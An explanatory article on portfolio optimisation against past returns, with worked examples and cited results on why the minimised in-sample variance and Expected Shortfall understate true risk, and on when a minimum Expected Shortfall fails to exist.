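# Optimising a portfolio against past returns: why the optimised risk figure misleads, and what robust methods do about it

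## What it means to optimise a portfolio against past returns

Portfolio optimisation means calculating how to divide money among a set of assets. The investor picks a measure of risk, may set a return that the portfolio has to reach, and has a computer search for the division with the least risk. Harry Markowitz set out the classic version in 1952, with variance as the measure. The investor cares about risk over the coming month or year, but nobody knows the distribution of future returns. The computer therefore minimises risk over a record of past returns, and the investor hopes that the answer carries over. Most problems with optimised portfolios come from using past returns in place of future ones.

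### Weights, scenarios and three measures of risk

A portfolio of N assets is a list of weights, x = (x₁, …, x_N), where xᵢ is the share of the money in asset i and the weights add up to 1. Many investors also require every weight to be zero or more, which rules out short selling (borrowing an asset and selling it, to gain if its price falls). The data are T past return vectors r₁, …, r_T, one per day, week or month, each listing the returns of all N assets in that period. Together they form the scenario set, and each is treated as a possible outcome for the next period with probability 1/T. The portfolio's return in scenario t is the weighted sum x·r_t, and its loss is −x·r_t.

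The table below gives ten invented weekly returns, in per cent, for a share A, a steadier fund B, and a portfolio with half the money in each. So N is 2 and T is 10.

| Week | A | B | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 7 | −6 | −1 | −3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
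| 10 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. The half-and-half portfolio returns 0.5% on average. Its ten squared distances add up to 40, so its variance is 4 and its standard deviation is 2%. A week far above the mean adds as much to variance as a week equally far below it.

Value-at-Risk (VaR) measures only losses. At level β, it is the smallest figure α such that the loss is no greater than α with probability at least β. The three largest losses of the half-and-half portfolio are 3.5%, 2% and 1%. At the 80% level, at least eight weeks in ten must have losses no greater than the VaR, so the VaR is the third-largest loss, 1%.

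Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. At the 80% level, those are the two worst weeks, so the ES is (3.5 + 2)/2 = 2.75%. Many papers call ES conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. It is never smaller than the VaR at the same level.

| | All in A | Half in each | All in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Variance | 10.01 | 4.00 | 2.81 |
| VaR at 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
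| ES at 80% | 5.0 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

All three portfolios have the same VaR, although A lost 6% in its worst week and B never lost more than 3%. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that the largest loss can be made much larger without changing the VaR. They count this as a strength where the data on extreme losses are poor, because VaR estimates are then more stable than CVaR estimates. It is a weakness where an investor can take on the risk of rare, enormous losses, for example by selling unhedged options.

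Practitioners usually set β at 90%, 95% or 99%. Wang (2021) notes in *Goodhart’s Law and Risk Optimization* that the Basel rules for banks replaced VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5%. Ten weeks of returns are too few for levels like these, since the worst 5% of ten weeks is half a week. The definition of ES allows for this by counting part of a scenario. Sarykalin and colleagues give an example with six equally likely losses at the level 7/12. The tail holds two and a half scenarios, so the two largest losses get a weight of 2/5 each and the third-largest gets 1/5. When the tail holds less than one scenario, ES is the largest loss in the sample, so the half-and-half portfolio's ES at 95% is its 3.5% loss in week 7.

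### The plain problem and its linear programme

The basic problem is to choose the weights x that minimise a risk measure computed on the T scenarios. An investor who wants a required return R adds the condition x·m ≥ R, where m is the vector of the assets' average returns. *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009) sets out both versions for variance and for ES. The version without the condition gives the global minimum-risk portfolio and doesn't require estimates of average returns, so it avoids the errors in m that the condition adds to those in the risk measure. Statisticians call this procedure sample average approximation, because it treats the sample as if it were the true distribution. Distributionally robust methods instead minimise risk under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a family of distributions close to the sample.

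When the risk measure is variance, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves easily. VaR is much harder to minimise. It can have many local minima as a function of the weights, and *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk* describes how minimising it over scenarios requires integer programming, which becomes harder as T grows. That paper therefore uses ES as a proxy for VaR. An investor who does the same is relying on a second proxy, because VaR on past returns is already a proxy for future risk.

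ES looks no easier at first, since its definition starts from the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. They introduced a function with one extra variable, a trial threshold α:

F(x, α) = α + [1 / ((1 − β)T)] × Σₜ max(−x·r_t − α, 0)

The sum is the total amount by which losses exceed the threshold α across all T scenarios. The divisor (1 − β)T is the number of scenarios in the tail. For fixed weights, the minimum of F over α is the ES, and the smallest α that achieves it is the VaR.

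In the half-and-half portfolio, the tail holds two scenarios, so F is α plus half the total amount by which losses exceed α. At α = 0, three losses exceed it, by 1, 2 and 3.5, so F = 0 + 6.5/2 = 3.25. At α = 1, two losses exceed it, by 1 and 2.5, so F = 1 + 3.5/2 = 2.75. At α = 3, only the week 7 loss exceeds it, by 0.5, so F = 3 + 0.5/2 = 3.25. The minimum of F is 2.75, which is the ES calculated earlier. F takes this value for every α from 1 to 2, and the left end of that interval is the VaR.

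Rockafellar and Uryasev then proved that one can minimise F over the weights and the threshold together, without computing the VaR first. A variable u_t for each scenario removes the "max", and the problem becomes:

minimise α + [1 / ((1 − β)T)] × Σₜ u_t

subject to u_t ≥ 0 and u_t ≥ −x·r_t − α for every scenario t,

with x₁ + … + x_N = 1, every xᵢ ≥ 0, and x·m ≥ R if there is a required return.

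Each u_t stands for the overshoot in scenario t. Minimising the objective pushes each u_t down to the larger of its two lower bounds, which is the overshoot. The objective and constraints are linear in the N weights, the T overshoots and α, so linear programming solves the problem whatever the shape of the return distribution. The 1999 proofs assume continuous distributions, but a sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to distributions made of scenarios.

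On the ten invented weeks, with a required return of 0.5%, the optimal portfolio puts half the money in each asset. Holding less of A would miss the required return, and holding more would raise the ES. Without a required return, the minimum-ES portfolio has one ninth of the money in A and eight ninths in B, with an ES of 2.06%. Three weeks determine this mix. Week 4 has the largest loss, and weeks 7 and 8 tie for the second largest. If B had gained 1% in week 8 instead of losing 2%, the minimum-ES portfolio would have held no A, even with the other nine weeks unchanged.

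The 2.06% is the portfolio's in-sample risk, meaning its risk on the same scenarios that determined its weights. Its out-of-sample risk is the risk of the same weights on other returns, or under the true distribution where that is known. The figure's optimism is the out-of-sample risk minus the in-sample risk. Wang calls true risk minus perceived risk the insolvency gap, and separates it from the optimality gap, which compares the chosen portfolio's true risk with the lowest true risk that any allowed portfolio could have had. A portfolio can have a small optimality gap and a large insolvency gap, in which case the investor holds nearly the best portfolio available but believes it to be much safer than it is.

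The choice of risk measure would matter less if returns followed a normal distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the same portfolio would then minimise variance, VaR and ES, provided that β is at least 50% and the required return is a binding constraint. They used this result to check their method on three assets: the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares. The result holds for the true distribution, but the minimum-variance and minimum-ES portfolios generally differ on a finite sample, even one drawn from normal returns.

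### Why there are so few scenarios

More scenarios would shrink the problem, but they would have to include older returns, from when the economy was different. Lim and colleagues observe that risk managers rarely use data more than five years old, because the distribution of returns changes over longer periods. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) reports that bank regulators then required at least one year of data and usually no more. Even recent data may be unrepresentative. Before the Russian crisis of 1998, markets had been calm for about five years, and financial firms had fitted their risk models to those years.

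Tail measures make the shortage worse, because most scenarios affect them only by falling outside the tail. The counts below assume 250 trading days a year.

| Record | T | Scenarios in the worst 5% | Scenarios in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, monthly | 60 | 3 | 0.6 |
| One year, daily | 250 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Five years, weekly | 260 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Five years, daily | 1,250 | 62.5 | 12.5 |

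An investor who minimises ES at 99% on five years of monthly data is minimising the loss in the worst month. Daily data give 1,250 scenarios, but they cover the same five years, so if those years contain only one crash, the daily data do too. The number of assets also matters. With 100 shares and 60 months, the ratio N/T is about 1.7, so there are more weights to choose than months of data.

### Goodhart's law

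Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the trouble with measures that people act on. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote of British monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which was about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

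Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Each involves a goal and a proxy for it. For an investor, the goal is low future risk and the proxy is the in-sample risk figure.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only a proxy that equals the goal plus random error, because selecting the best proxy value also selects for a favourable error. The portfolio with the lowest in-sample risk is therefore likely to be one whose bad weeks happened to fall outside the sample. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

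In the extremal variant, selecting on the proxy leads to cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. An optimiser run on data from calm years may put most of the money into an asset whose price was steady only because the sample contained no crisis. Selection alone is enough to cause this, even if nobody reacts to it.

Causal failures arise when acting on a measure changes the system it measures. When many banks sell the same assets to get back under a risk limit, their selling raises the volatility used to calculate their risk. Daníelsson describes this happening in 1998, when volatility for some assets went from 16 to 40 and many firms breached their VaR limits at once. They all moved to safer assets together, which amplified the price falls. An investor who chooses weights from past returns and is too small to move prices does not cause this kind of failure but may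 suffer from it.

The adversarial variant requires other people with their own aims. A trader whose bonus depends on profit and who must stay within a VaR limit has a reason to seek positions that look safe under VaR. Wang gives the example of the Swiss bank UBS, whose risk systems treated top-rated securities as essentially riskless even though the securities paid a premium. Between February 2006 and September 2007, the bank increased its holdings of top-rated collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) more than tenfold.

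Some writers deny that the noise-only case is an example of Goodhart's law. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, says that spurious regularities are not the point of the law. On that reading, Goodhart was concerned with genuine regularities that depend on the policy in force and break when a change of policy changes people's behaviour. An investor who overfits to sixty months of returns has changed nobody's behaviour. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects on statistical grounds that selecting on a proxy does not make it a worse measure than it was before if proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated but still rise together. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed.

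The objection is right about the history, and a good deal of overfitting has nothing to do with markets reacting. Its statistical argument is weaker. The in-sample figure is a roughly fair estimate of risk for a portfolio fixed in advance, but it is too low on average for the portfolio that minimises it, so making it the target does make it a worse estimate of risk. It may still be a useful guide to which portfolio to hold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal. When large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal.

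## Proofs that the minimised in-sample risk is too low

The in-sample risk of the portfolio that minimises it is, on average, lower than that portfolio's true risk. The proof takes three steps and assumes that the risk estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed portfolio, the estimate's average over all the samples the market might have produced equals the true risk.

### The minimum of many unbiased estimates

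Let ρ(x) be the true risk of portfolio x, and ρ̂(x) its risk in the sample. Let x* be the unknown portfolio with the lowest true risk, and x̂ the portfolio the computer finds, which has the lowest in-sample risk.

1. In every sample, ρ̂(x̂) ≤ ρ̂(x*), because no portfolio has a lower in-sample risk than x̂.
2. The average of ρ̂(x*) over all samples is ρ(x*), because x* does not depend on the sample. The average of ρ̂(x̂) is therefore at most ρ(x*).
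3. In every sample, ρ(x*) ≤ ρ(x̂), because no portfolio has a lower true risk than x*.

The average in-sample risk of the chosen portfolio is at most the minimum true risk, which is at most the true risk of the chosen portfolio.

All three numbers can be computed in a small example. Suppose fund A has a true risk of 10 and fund B a true risk of 11. The estimate for each fund is equally likely to be 2 too low or 2 too high, independently of the other. The investor buys the fund with the lower estimate. Four samples are possible, each with probability 1/4.

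| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Fund chosen | Reported risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | A | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 13 | A | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 9 | B | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | A | 12 | 10 |
| | | Average | 9.25 | 10.25 |

The reported risk averages 9.25, the true minimum is 10, and the true risk of the chosen fund averages 10.25. The optimism is 10.25 − 9.25 = 1. The inequality holds on average but can fail in a single sample, as it does in the fourth, where the reported risk is too high.

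Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved for sample average approximation in general that the in-sample minimum is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. Their proof does not require convexity or smoothness, so it covers problems in which an investor must buy whole lots. It also does not require independent scenarios, as long as the estimate is unbiased. They explain that someone who optimises over only some of the possible outcomes has "inside information" about them and fits the decision to them.

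They also proved that the expected minimum never falls when a scenario is added to the sample. An average over T + 1 scenarios equals the mean of the T + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one scenario. Choosing a separate portfolio to minimise each smaller average gives a mean at least as low as choosing one portfolio for all of them. On average, a shorter record therefore gives the same or a lower minimised risk than a longer record from the same market.

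Mak and colleagues used the inequality to test solutions. They solved the problem on 30 separate batches of simulated scenarios, and the average of the 30 minima gave a statistical lower bound on the true minimum. They then used fresh scenarios to estimate the true objective value of a candidate solution. The difference between that estimate and the lower bound limited how far the candidate could be from the best. An investor can copy the method with simulated returns but has only one history of actual returns.

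The conditions fit some portfolio problems better than others. For variance, dividing by T − 1 makes the estimate unbiased when the scenarios are independent, while dividing by T makes it slightly too low even before any optimisation. For ES, Rockafellar and Uryasev's function F is an average over scenarios at fixed weights and a fixed threshold, so the proof covers the joint minimum over weights and threshold. The proof does not cover VaR, because the sample VaR is a quantile and is not generally unbiased. The set of allowed portfolios must also be the same in every sample. A required return breaks this condition if the investor estimates average returns from the same scenarios, because the truly best portfolio will appear to miss the requirement in some samples, and step 1 can then fail.

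### The optimizer's curse

The same effect is known in decision analysis, where it occurs in choices between projects. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment because the chosen option is worth zero. For 30 such options, Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure for the disappointment of about two standard deviations.

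The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. A programming error made the disappointment figures in the 2006 paper wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. At Δ = 1, for example, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The last column below, calculated from their results, is Δ times the chance of a wrong choice. Since a wrong choice loses at least Δ in true value, this is the least that wrong choices can lose on average.

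| Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Average value lost to wrong choices, at least about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The table shows two separate harms. An investor may believe a risk figure that is too low, and may hold a worse portfolio than a simpler method would have given. When the three options are equally good, the reported figure is at its most misleading, but the choice of portfolio does no harm. In the two-fund example, the reported risk is 1 too low on average, but the optimised choice is still better than a naive one. Its true risk averages 10.25, compared with 10.5 for an investor who chooses by tossing a coin.

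Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst first states how the true values of such options usually vary (the prior distribution) and how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule then gives each option a posterior mean, which is the average true value of an option with that estimate. The analyst ranks the options by posterior mean and reports the winner's. If true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise also has standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is half the estimate.

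When the noise is equal, every estimate shrinks in the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, but unequal noise can change the ranking. For example, under the same prior, an option with an estimate of 1.5 and a noise variance of 4 has a posterior mean of 0.3, while one with an estimate of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25 has a posterior mean of 0.8 and moves ahead.

The corrected figure is right on average because the choice depends only on the estimates, and the posterior mean is the average true value given those estimates. modsimopt's *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and also shows that choosing by posterior means does at least as well on average as choosing by the raw estimates. Both results depend on the prior matching the process that generates the true values. People who know little tend to state priors that are too wide, which shrink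 the estimates too little and leave some of the optimism in place.

A second, independent set of estimates also gives an unbiased figure, without needing a prior. If the analyst chooses an option with one set and reports its value from the other, the expected surprise is zero. The drawback is that each set holds only part of the data. An investor who keeps back half of the T scenarios for testing gets an unbiased risk figure for a portfolio chosen on the other T/2, but that portfolio is usually worse than one chosen on all T.

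### The size of the error for minimum-variance portfolios

The inequality gives only the direction of the error. For the minimum-variance portfolio there is also a formula for its size. Let σ be the volatility (the standard deviation of returns) of the portfolio with the lowest true variance. When N and T are both large,

in-sample volatility ≈ σ × √(1 − N/T)

out-of-sample volatility ≈ σ / √(1 − N/T).

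Bouchaud and Potters (2009), in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, give these formulas for independent, identically distributed returns with any true correlation matrix. The in-sample risk is therefore 1 − N/T times the out-of-sample risk.

The ratio N/T comes from a regression argument. Because the weights add up to 1, the portfolio's return equals r_N − Σ xᵢ(r_N − rᵢ), where the sum has N − 1 terms. Minimising its variance amounts to a least-squares regression of the last asset's returns on the differences r_N − rᵢ, and the portfolio's return is the residual. Fitting N − 1 coefficients to T observations makes the residuals too small. For normal returns with mean zero, the in-sample variance averages (T − N + 1)/T times the true minimum. On new data, errors in the coefficients make the residuals larger, and the variance averages (T − 1)/(T − N) times the true minimum. For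 large N and T, these factors approach 1 − N/T and 1/(1 − N/T).

With 100 shares, one year of daily returns (T = 250) and a true minimum volatility of 10% a year, N/T is 0.4 and √(1 − N/T) is about 0.775. The optimised portfolio's volatility is about 7.7% in-sample and about 12.9% out-of-sample, so the optimism is 5.2 percentage points. The out-of-sample volatility is also 2.9 points above the true minimum, which is the optimality gap in Wang's sense.

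| Days of data for 100 shares | N/T | In-sample volatility | Out-of-sample volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 500 | 0.20 | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| 250 | 0.40 | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| 125 | 0.80 | 4.5% | 22.4% |
| 105 | 0.95 | 2.2% | 45.8% |

As N/T, the ratio of assets to scenarios, nears 1, the reported risk falls towards zero while the true risk grows without limit. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) derive both limits in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*. With more assets than scenarios, the formulas no longer apply, but the reported risk is still too low. For 100 shares and 60 months of returns, at least 40 independent mixes of the shares have exactly zero variance in the sample. An investor can almost always combine them into a portfolio that appears to have no risk.

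The cause is visible in the sample covariance matrix, which holds the estimated variance of every asset and covariance of every pair. Suppose that all the assets are uncorrelated and have a true variance of 1. Every mix whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has a true variance of 1. In a large sample with N/T = 0.4, however, the sample variances of these mixes range from about 0.14 to about 2.7. The optimiser puts large weights on the mixes with low sample variance, which in this case is low only because of noise.

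Under the formulas' assumptions, an investor can correct the risk figure by dividing the in-sample volatility by 1 − N/T. In the example, 7.7% divided by 0.6 is about 12.9%. This correction does not change the portfolio itself.

Adjusting the covariance matrix before optimising can also improve the portfolio. One common method, linear shrinkage, averages the sample matrix with a simpler one, such as the matrix for uncorrelated assets with equal variances. It resembles Smith and Winkler's correction, and Bun and colleagues derive it from a particular prior on the true matrix. In large portfolios, the best adjustment of this general type gives a lower out-of-sample risk than the raw sample matrix, and the risk calculated from the adjusted matrix equals the out-of-sample risk. This result, like the Bayesian correction in general, depends on assumptions about how returns arise.

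### Assumptions and fat tails

The formulas assume that all T scenarios and future returns come from the same unchanging distribution, that the investor may sell short, and that any expected returns in the problem are not estimated from the sample. Bun and colleagues also assume that the expected returns have no particular relation to the risk structure of the assets, an assumption they call not necessarily realistic. The regression argument does not need it for the global minimum-variance portfolio, which uses no expected returns.

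A ban on short selling limits how heavily the optimiser can invest in combinations of assets that look low-risk in the sample. Rubio, Mestre and Palomar (2011), in *Performance analysis and optimal selection of large mean-variance portfolios under estimation risk*, note earlier work in which limits on the weights have the same effect as adding structure to the covariance estimate. The error in a long-only portfolio may therefore be smaller than one would expect from N/T. El Karoui (2012), in *High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs*, extends the analysis of risk underestimation to inequality constraints, which include short-selling bans.

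Fat tails make the underestimate worse. Bouchaud and Potters describe a model in which a common volatility multiplies all returns on a given day, so all assets are volatile on the same days. The underestimate is larger in this model than for normal returns, and El Karoui finds the same for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the model. Intuitively, the most volatile days dominate the sums of squares, so a sample of 250 days is effectively smaller.

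Hu (2025), in *Statistical Properties of Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization*, proves that the in-sample minimum variance approaches the true minimum as T grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof keeps the number of assets fixed, so N/T goes to zero. If an investor with twice as much data also buys twice as many assets, N/T does not change, and neither does the proportional error given by the formulas. The 1/√T result also requires returns to have a finite fourth moment (the average fourth power), and Hu's simulations illustrate how the normal approximation to the error can fail without one. This condition may not hold for asset returns, because Bouchaud and Potters put their tail exponent between 3 and 5, and the fourth moment is finite only above 4.

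Using more frequent data only partly solves the problem. Bouchaud and Potters point to the Epps effect, in which measured correlations between shares rise as the return interval lengthens from five minutes to a few days. Five-minute returns give a much larger T, but their correlation matrix differs somewhat from the one that matters to an investor who holds shares for months.

### Checks on simulated and real returns

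Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, tested the formulas on simulated normal returns, where they knew the true covariance matrix. They expressed volatilities as multiples of the true minimum. With 500 assets and 750 periods, the in-sample figure averaged 0.57 and the true risk of the chosen portfolio averaged 1.73. The formulas give 0.58 and 1.73. With 100 assets and 600 periods, the simulated averages were 0.92 and 1.09. The results barely changed when they added a strong common market movement to the simulated returns.

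Pafka and Kondor then took daily returns on 400 large US shares from 1991 to 1996 and split the shares into four groups of 100. They optimised each group on 600 days and measured risk on the other 600. Realised volatility was 1.36 times the in-sample figure, while their simulations with the same N and T gave 1.19. Swapping the two periods gave 1.44, so a rise in volatility during the second period does not explain the gap. When they put alternate days into the two samples, the ratio fell to 1.22. The noise of a finite sample accounts for a ratio of about 1.2, and they suggest that volatility changing over time may account for the rest.

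An earlier empirical study with a far larger N/T (406 assets and 654 days) found a realised risk about three times the predicted one. The formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − 406/654), or about 2.6. Sampling noise therefore explains most of the gap, which had led some researchers to doubt whether sample covariance matrices were of any use. The remaining excess of roughly 15% is about as large as in the four groups of 100 shares before Pafka and Kondor mixed the days.

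The most telling check measured the risk of portfolios that had not been optimised. For 100 equally weighted assets and only 100 days of data, the ratio of measured to true risk was 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.07. At the same N and T, the formulas give the minimum-variance portfolio an in-sample risk of zero. The same noisy matrix gives a good estimate of the risk of a fixed portfolio but a useless one for the portfolio chosen to minimise that estimate, so risk managers could go on using such matrices to measure the risk of existing holdings.

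Pafka and Kondor also used the formula to limit portfolio size. For small N/T, the in-sample volatility is below the true minimum by a fraction of about N/(2T). They treat this as a lower bound on the error for real portfolios, because real markets add other errors. An investor who will accept an error of 10% must keep N/T below about 0.2, so five years of daily data would allow at most 250 assets. The in-sample volatility is about twice as far below the risk that the investor will actually bear, because the out-of-sample volatility is also above the true minimum.

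### When a simpler portfolio is better

Practitioners noticed the problem before physicists and statisticians had these formulas. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that the main fault of mean-variance optimisation is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in the inputs. He added that optimisation without constraints can give worse results than equal weights. He still judged the method superior to many ad hoc techniques because it combines the client's constraints with the available information in an orderly way. Unlike the variance formulas, his diagnosis also covers errors in expected returns.

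The phrase "error maximization" caught on, but some people thought it overstated the problem. Mark Kritzman called it hype in a 2006 article. Michaud (2019) replied that the article's evidence consisted of two example portfolios, one of them an allocation across eight countries. For variance alone, the formulas suggest both men could be right about their own cases. An investor who minimises the variance of eight assets on 60 months of data has an N/T of 0.13, and the portfolio's true volatility is only about 7% above the minimum. With 100 assets and 125 days of data, the true volatility is more than twice the minimum.

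The comparison with equal weights also depends on how far the equal-weight portfolio is from the true minimum. With 100 shares, 250 days and a true minimum of 10%, the optimised portfolio has a true volatility of about 12.9%. If the equal-weight portfolio has a true volatility of 15%, optimisation is worth doing even though its risk figure is badly wrong. If that volatility is 11%, the investor does better with equal weights. The optimised portfolio's in-sample volatility is about 7.7% in both cases. Rubio and colleagues call equal weighting a firm candidate when estimation error is severe, which in the formulas means N/T close to 1. If the assets are uncorrelated and equally volatile, equal weights are the true minimum, and optimising can only move the portfolio away from it.

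## Proofs about Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall under optimisation

Variance is never negative, so the lowest risk a minimum-variance portfolio can appear to have is zero. ES can be negative, as it is for a portfolio that gained money even in its worst weeks. With unlimited short selling, an optimiser may be able to lower ES without limit, in which case no minimum-ES portfolio exists. *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* (Kondor, Pafka and Nagy, 2005) reports that this happened in some simulated samples.

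### False arbitrage

The table gives four invented weekly returns, in per cent, for two assets. The last column gives the returns of a portfolio with five times the investor's money in A, paid for by selling B short.

| Week | A | B | A minus B | 5 × A − 4 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 11 |

A did better than B in all four weeks. If the investor puts w times the money in A and 1 − w in B, the largest loss is 3 − w per cent for any w above 0.5. The largest loss is 2% at w = 1, but at w = 5 the worst week is a gain of 2%, and at w = 1,000 it is a gain of 997%. With four scenarios, ES at any level from 75% upwards equals the largest loss, so ES has no minimum. The minimum-variance portfolio on the same four weeks is odd but finite, with 164% of the money in A and −64% in B.

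The position looks like an arbitrage, a trade that can gain but cannot lose. Real arbitrage is rare and disappears quickly, but a short sample can easily contain a false one. If A and B are independent assets with identical distributions, each has a 1 in 16 chance of beating the other in all four weeks, so the chance of a false arbitrage is 1 in 8.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that the failure is not peculiar to ES. It affects every coherent risk measure, meaning one that satisfies four axioms:

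- a portfolio that never loses has no positive risk;
- combining two portfolios never gives more risk than the sum of their risks;
- doubling a portfolio doubles its risk;
- adding a certain gain lowers the risk by the amount of that gain.

Suppose portfolio u beats portfolio v by at least m in every scenario. Buying a units of u and selling a units of v short costs nothing and gains at least a × m in every scenario. Adding this trade to any portfolio therefore lowers the risk by at least a × m, and nothing limits a, so the risk can be lowered without limit. The same is true of VaR, because the trade lowers the loss in every scenario. This holds even though VaR is not coherent, since the VaR of two positions together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs.

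With more than two assets, any mix may beat any other mix, so false arbitrage becomes much more likely. Kondor and colleagues found the exact probability for the largest loss, which is what ES measures when the tail holds no more than one scenario. Written as the chance that no minimum exists, their formula is:

P(no minimum) = (1 / 2^(T−1)) × [C(T−1, 0) + C(T−1, 1) + … + C(T−1, N−2)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For two assets and four scenarios the bracket is 1 and the result is 1/8, as before.

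They proved the formula by induction, but a counting argument also leads to it. A zero-cost trade combines the N − 1 differences between each other asset's return and the last one's, so it is a point in a space of N − 1 dimensions. Each scenario corresponds to a flat surface through the origin, with gains on one side and losses on the other. The T surfaces divide the space into regions, each with its own pattern of gains and losses, and the number of regions is twice the bracket in the formula. If returns are symmetric and no asset has a higher expected return than another, each of the 2^T possible patterns is equally likely to be among the regions, so the chance that the all-gains pattern appears is the number of regions divided by 2^T.

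For ten assets the formula gives:

| Scenarios | Chance that no minimum exists |
|---|---|
| 12 | 97% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 24 | 10% |
| 36 | 0.1% |

At the 97.5% level, ES equals the largest loss in any sample of up to 40 scenarios, so the table applies directly. The formula holds for any elliptical distribution, including fat-tailed ones, whatever the assets' volatilities and correlations.

### The boundary in N/T

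The change from having no minimum to having one becomes sharper as the portfolio grows. With 100 assets, the largest loss has no minimum more than 99.9% of the time on 150 scenarios and about once in 2,000 times on 250. When the number of assets N and the number of scenarios T are both very large, a minimum almost always exists if N/T is below 1/2 and almost never if it is above. For variance, the corresponding threshold is N/T = 1.

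Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard, in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated the boundary for ES at other levels. It is 0.4945 at the 80% level and practically 0.5 from about 90% upwards. At lower levels it falls, reaching zero at a level of zero, even though a lower level uses more of the data. This happens because ES has no minimum whenever some costless trade has a negative ES, which only requires its average return over the worst 1 − β of scenarios to be positive. A positive average over the worst half of the scenarios is easier to find by chance than a gain in every scenario. At a level of zero, ES is minus the average return, so any two assets with different sample averages provide such a trade.

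The formula for the largest loss has a proof, but the boundary for general ES comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that has no rigorous proof for this problem. Ciliberti and colleagues checked the boundary against direct solutions of the linear programme. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) also checked their replica results by simulation, and report complete agreement in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*.

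Samples inside the boundary have a minimum ES, but it can be far from the true value. As N/T approaches the boundary, the in-sample ES falls to zero while the out-of-sample ES grows without limit. For 100 assets, 250 days and the 97.5% level, solving the equations of Caccioli and colleagues gives an in-sample ES of about 0.26 times the true minimum and an out-of-sample ES of about 2.35 times that minimum. If the lowest possible ES is 10%, the optimised portfolio has an in-sample ES of 2.6% and a true ES of 23.5%. Minimising variance on the same data would give a portfolio with a true ES of about 12.9%. The calculation assumes normal returns with equal means, so the same portfolio minimises both true variance and true ES. Minimising ES on the sample gives a worse result because it does not use the sizes of returns outside the tail.

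### How many scenarios ES needs

Caccioli and colleagues used their equations to tabulate required sample sizes. Their error is the percentage by which the chosen portfolio's true ES exceeds the lowest possible one, so it measures how good the portfolio is, not how accurate the reported figure is. These are three of their entries at the 97.5% level, for an investor who works directly from past scenarios and for one who fits a normal distribution to the data and calculates ES from that.

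| Tolerated error | Scenarios per asset, direct | Scenarios per asset, fitted normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 13 |
| 10% | 35 | 7 |
| 25% | 12 | 3 |

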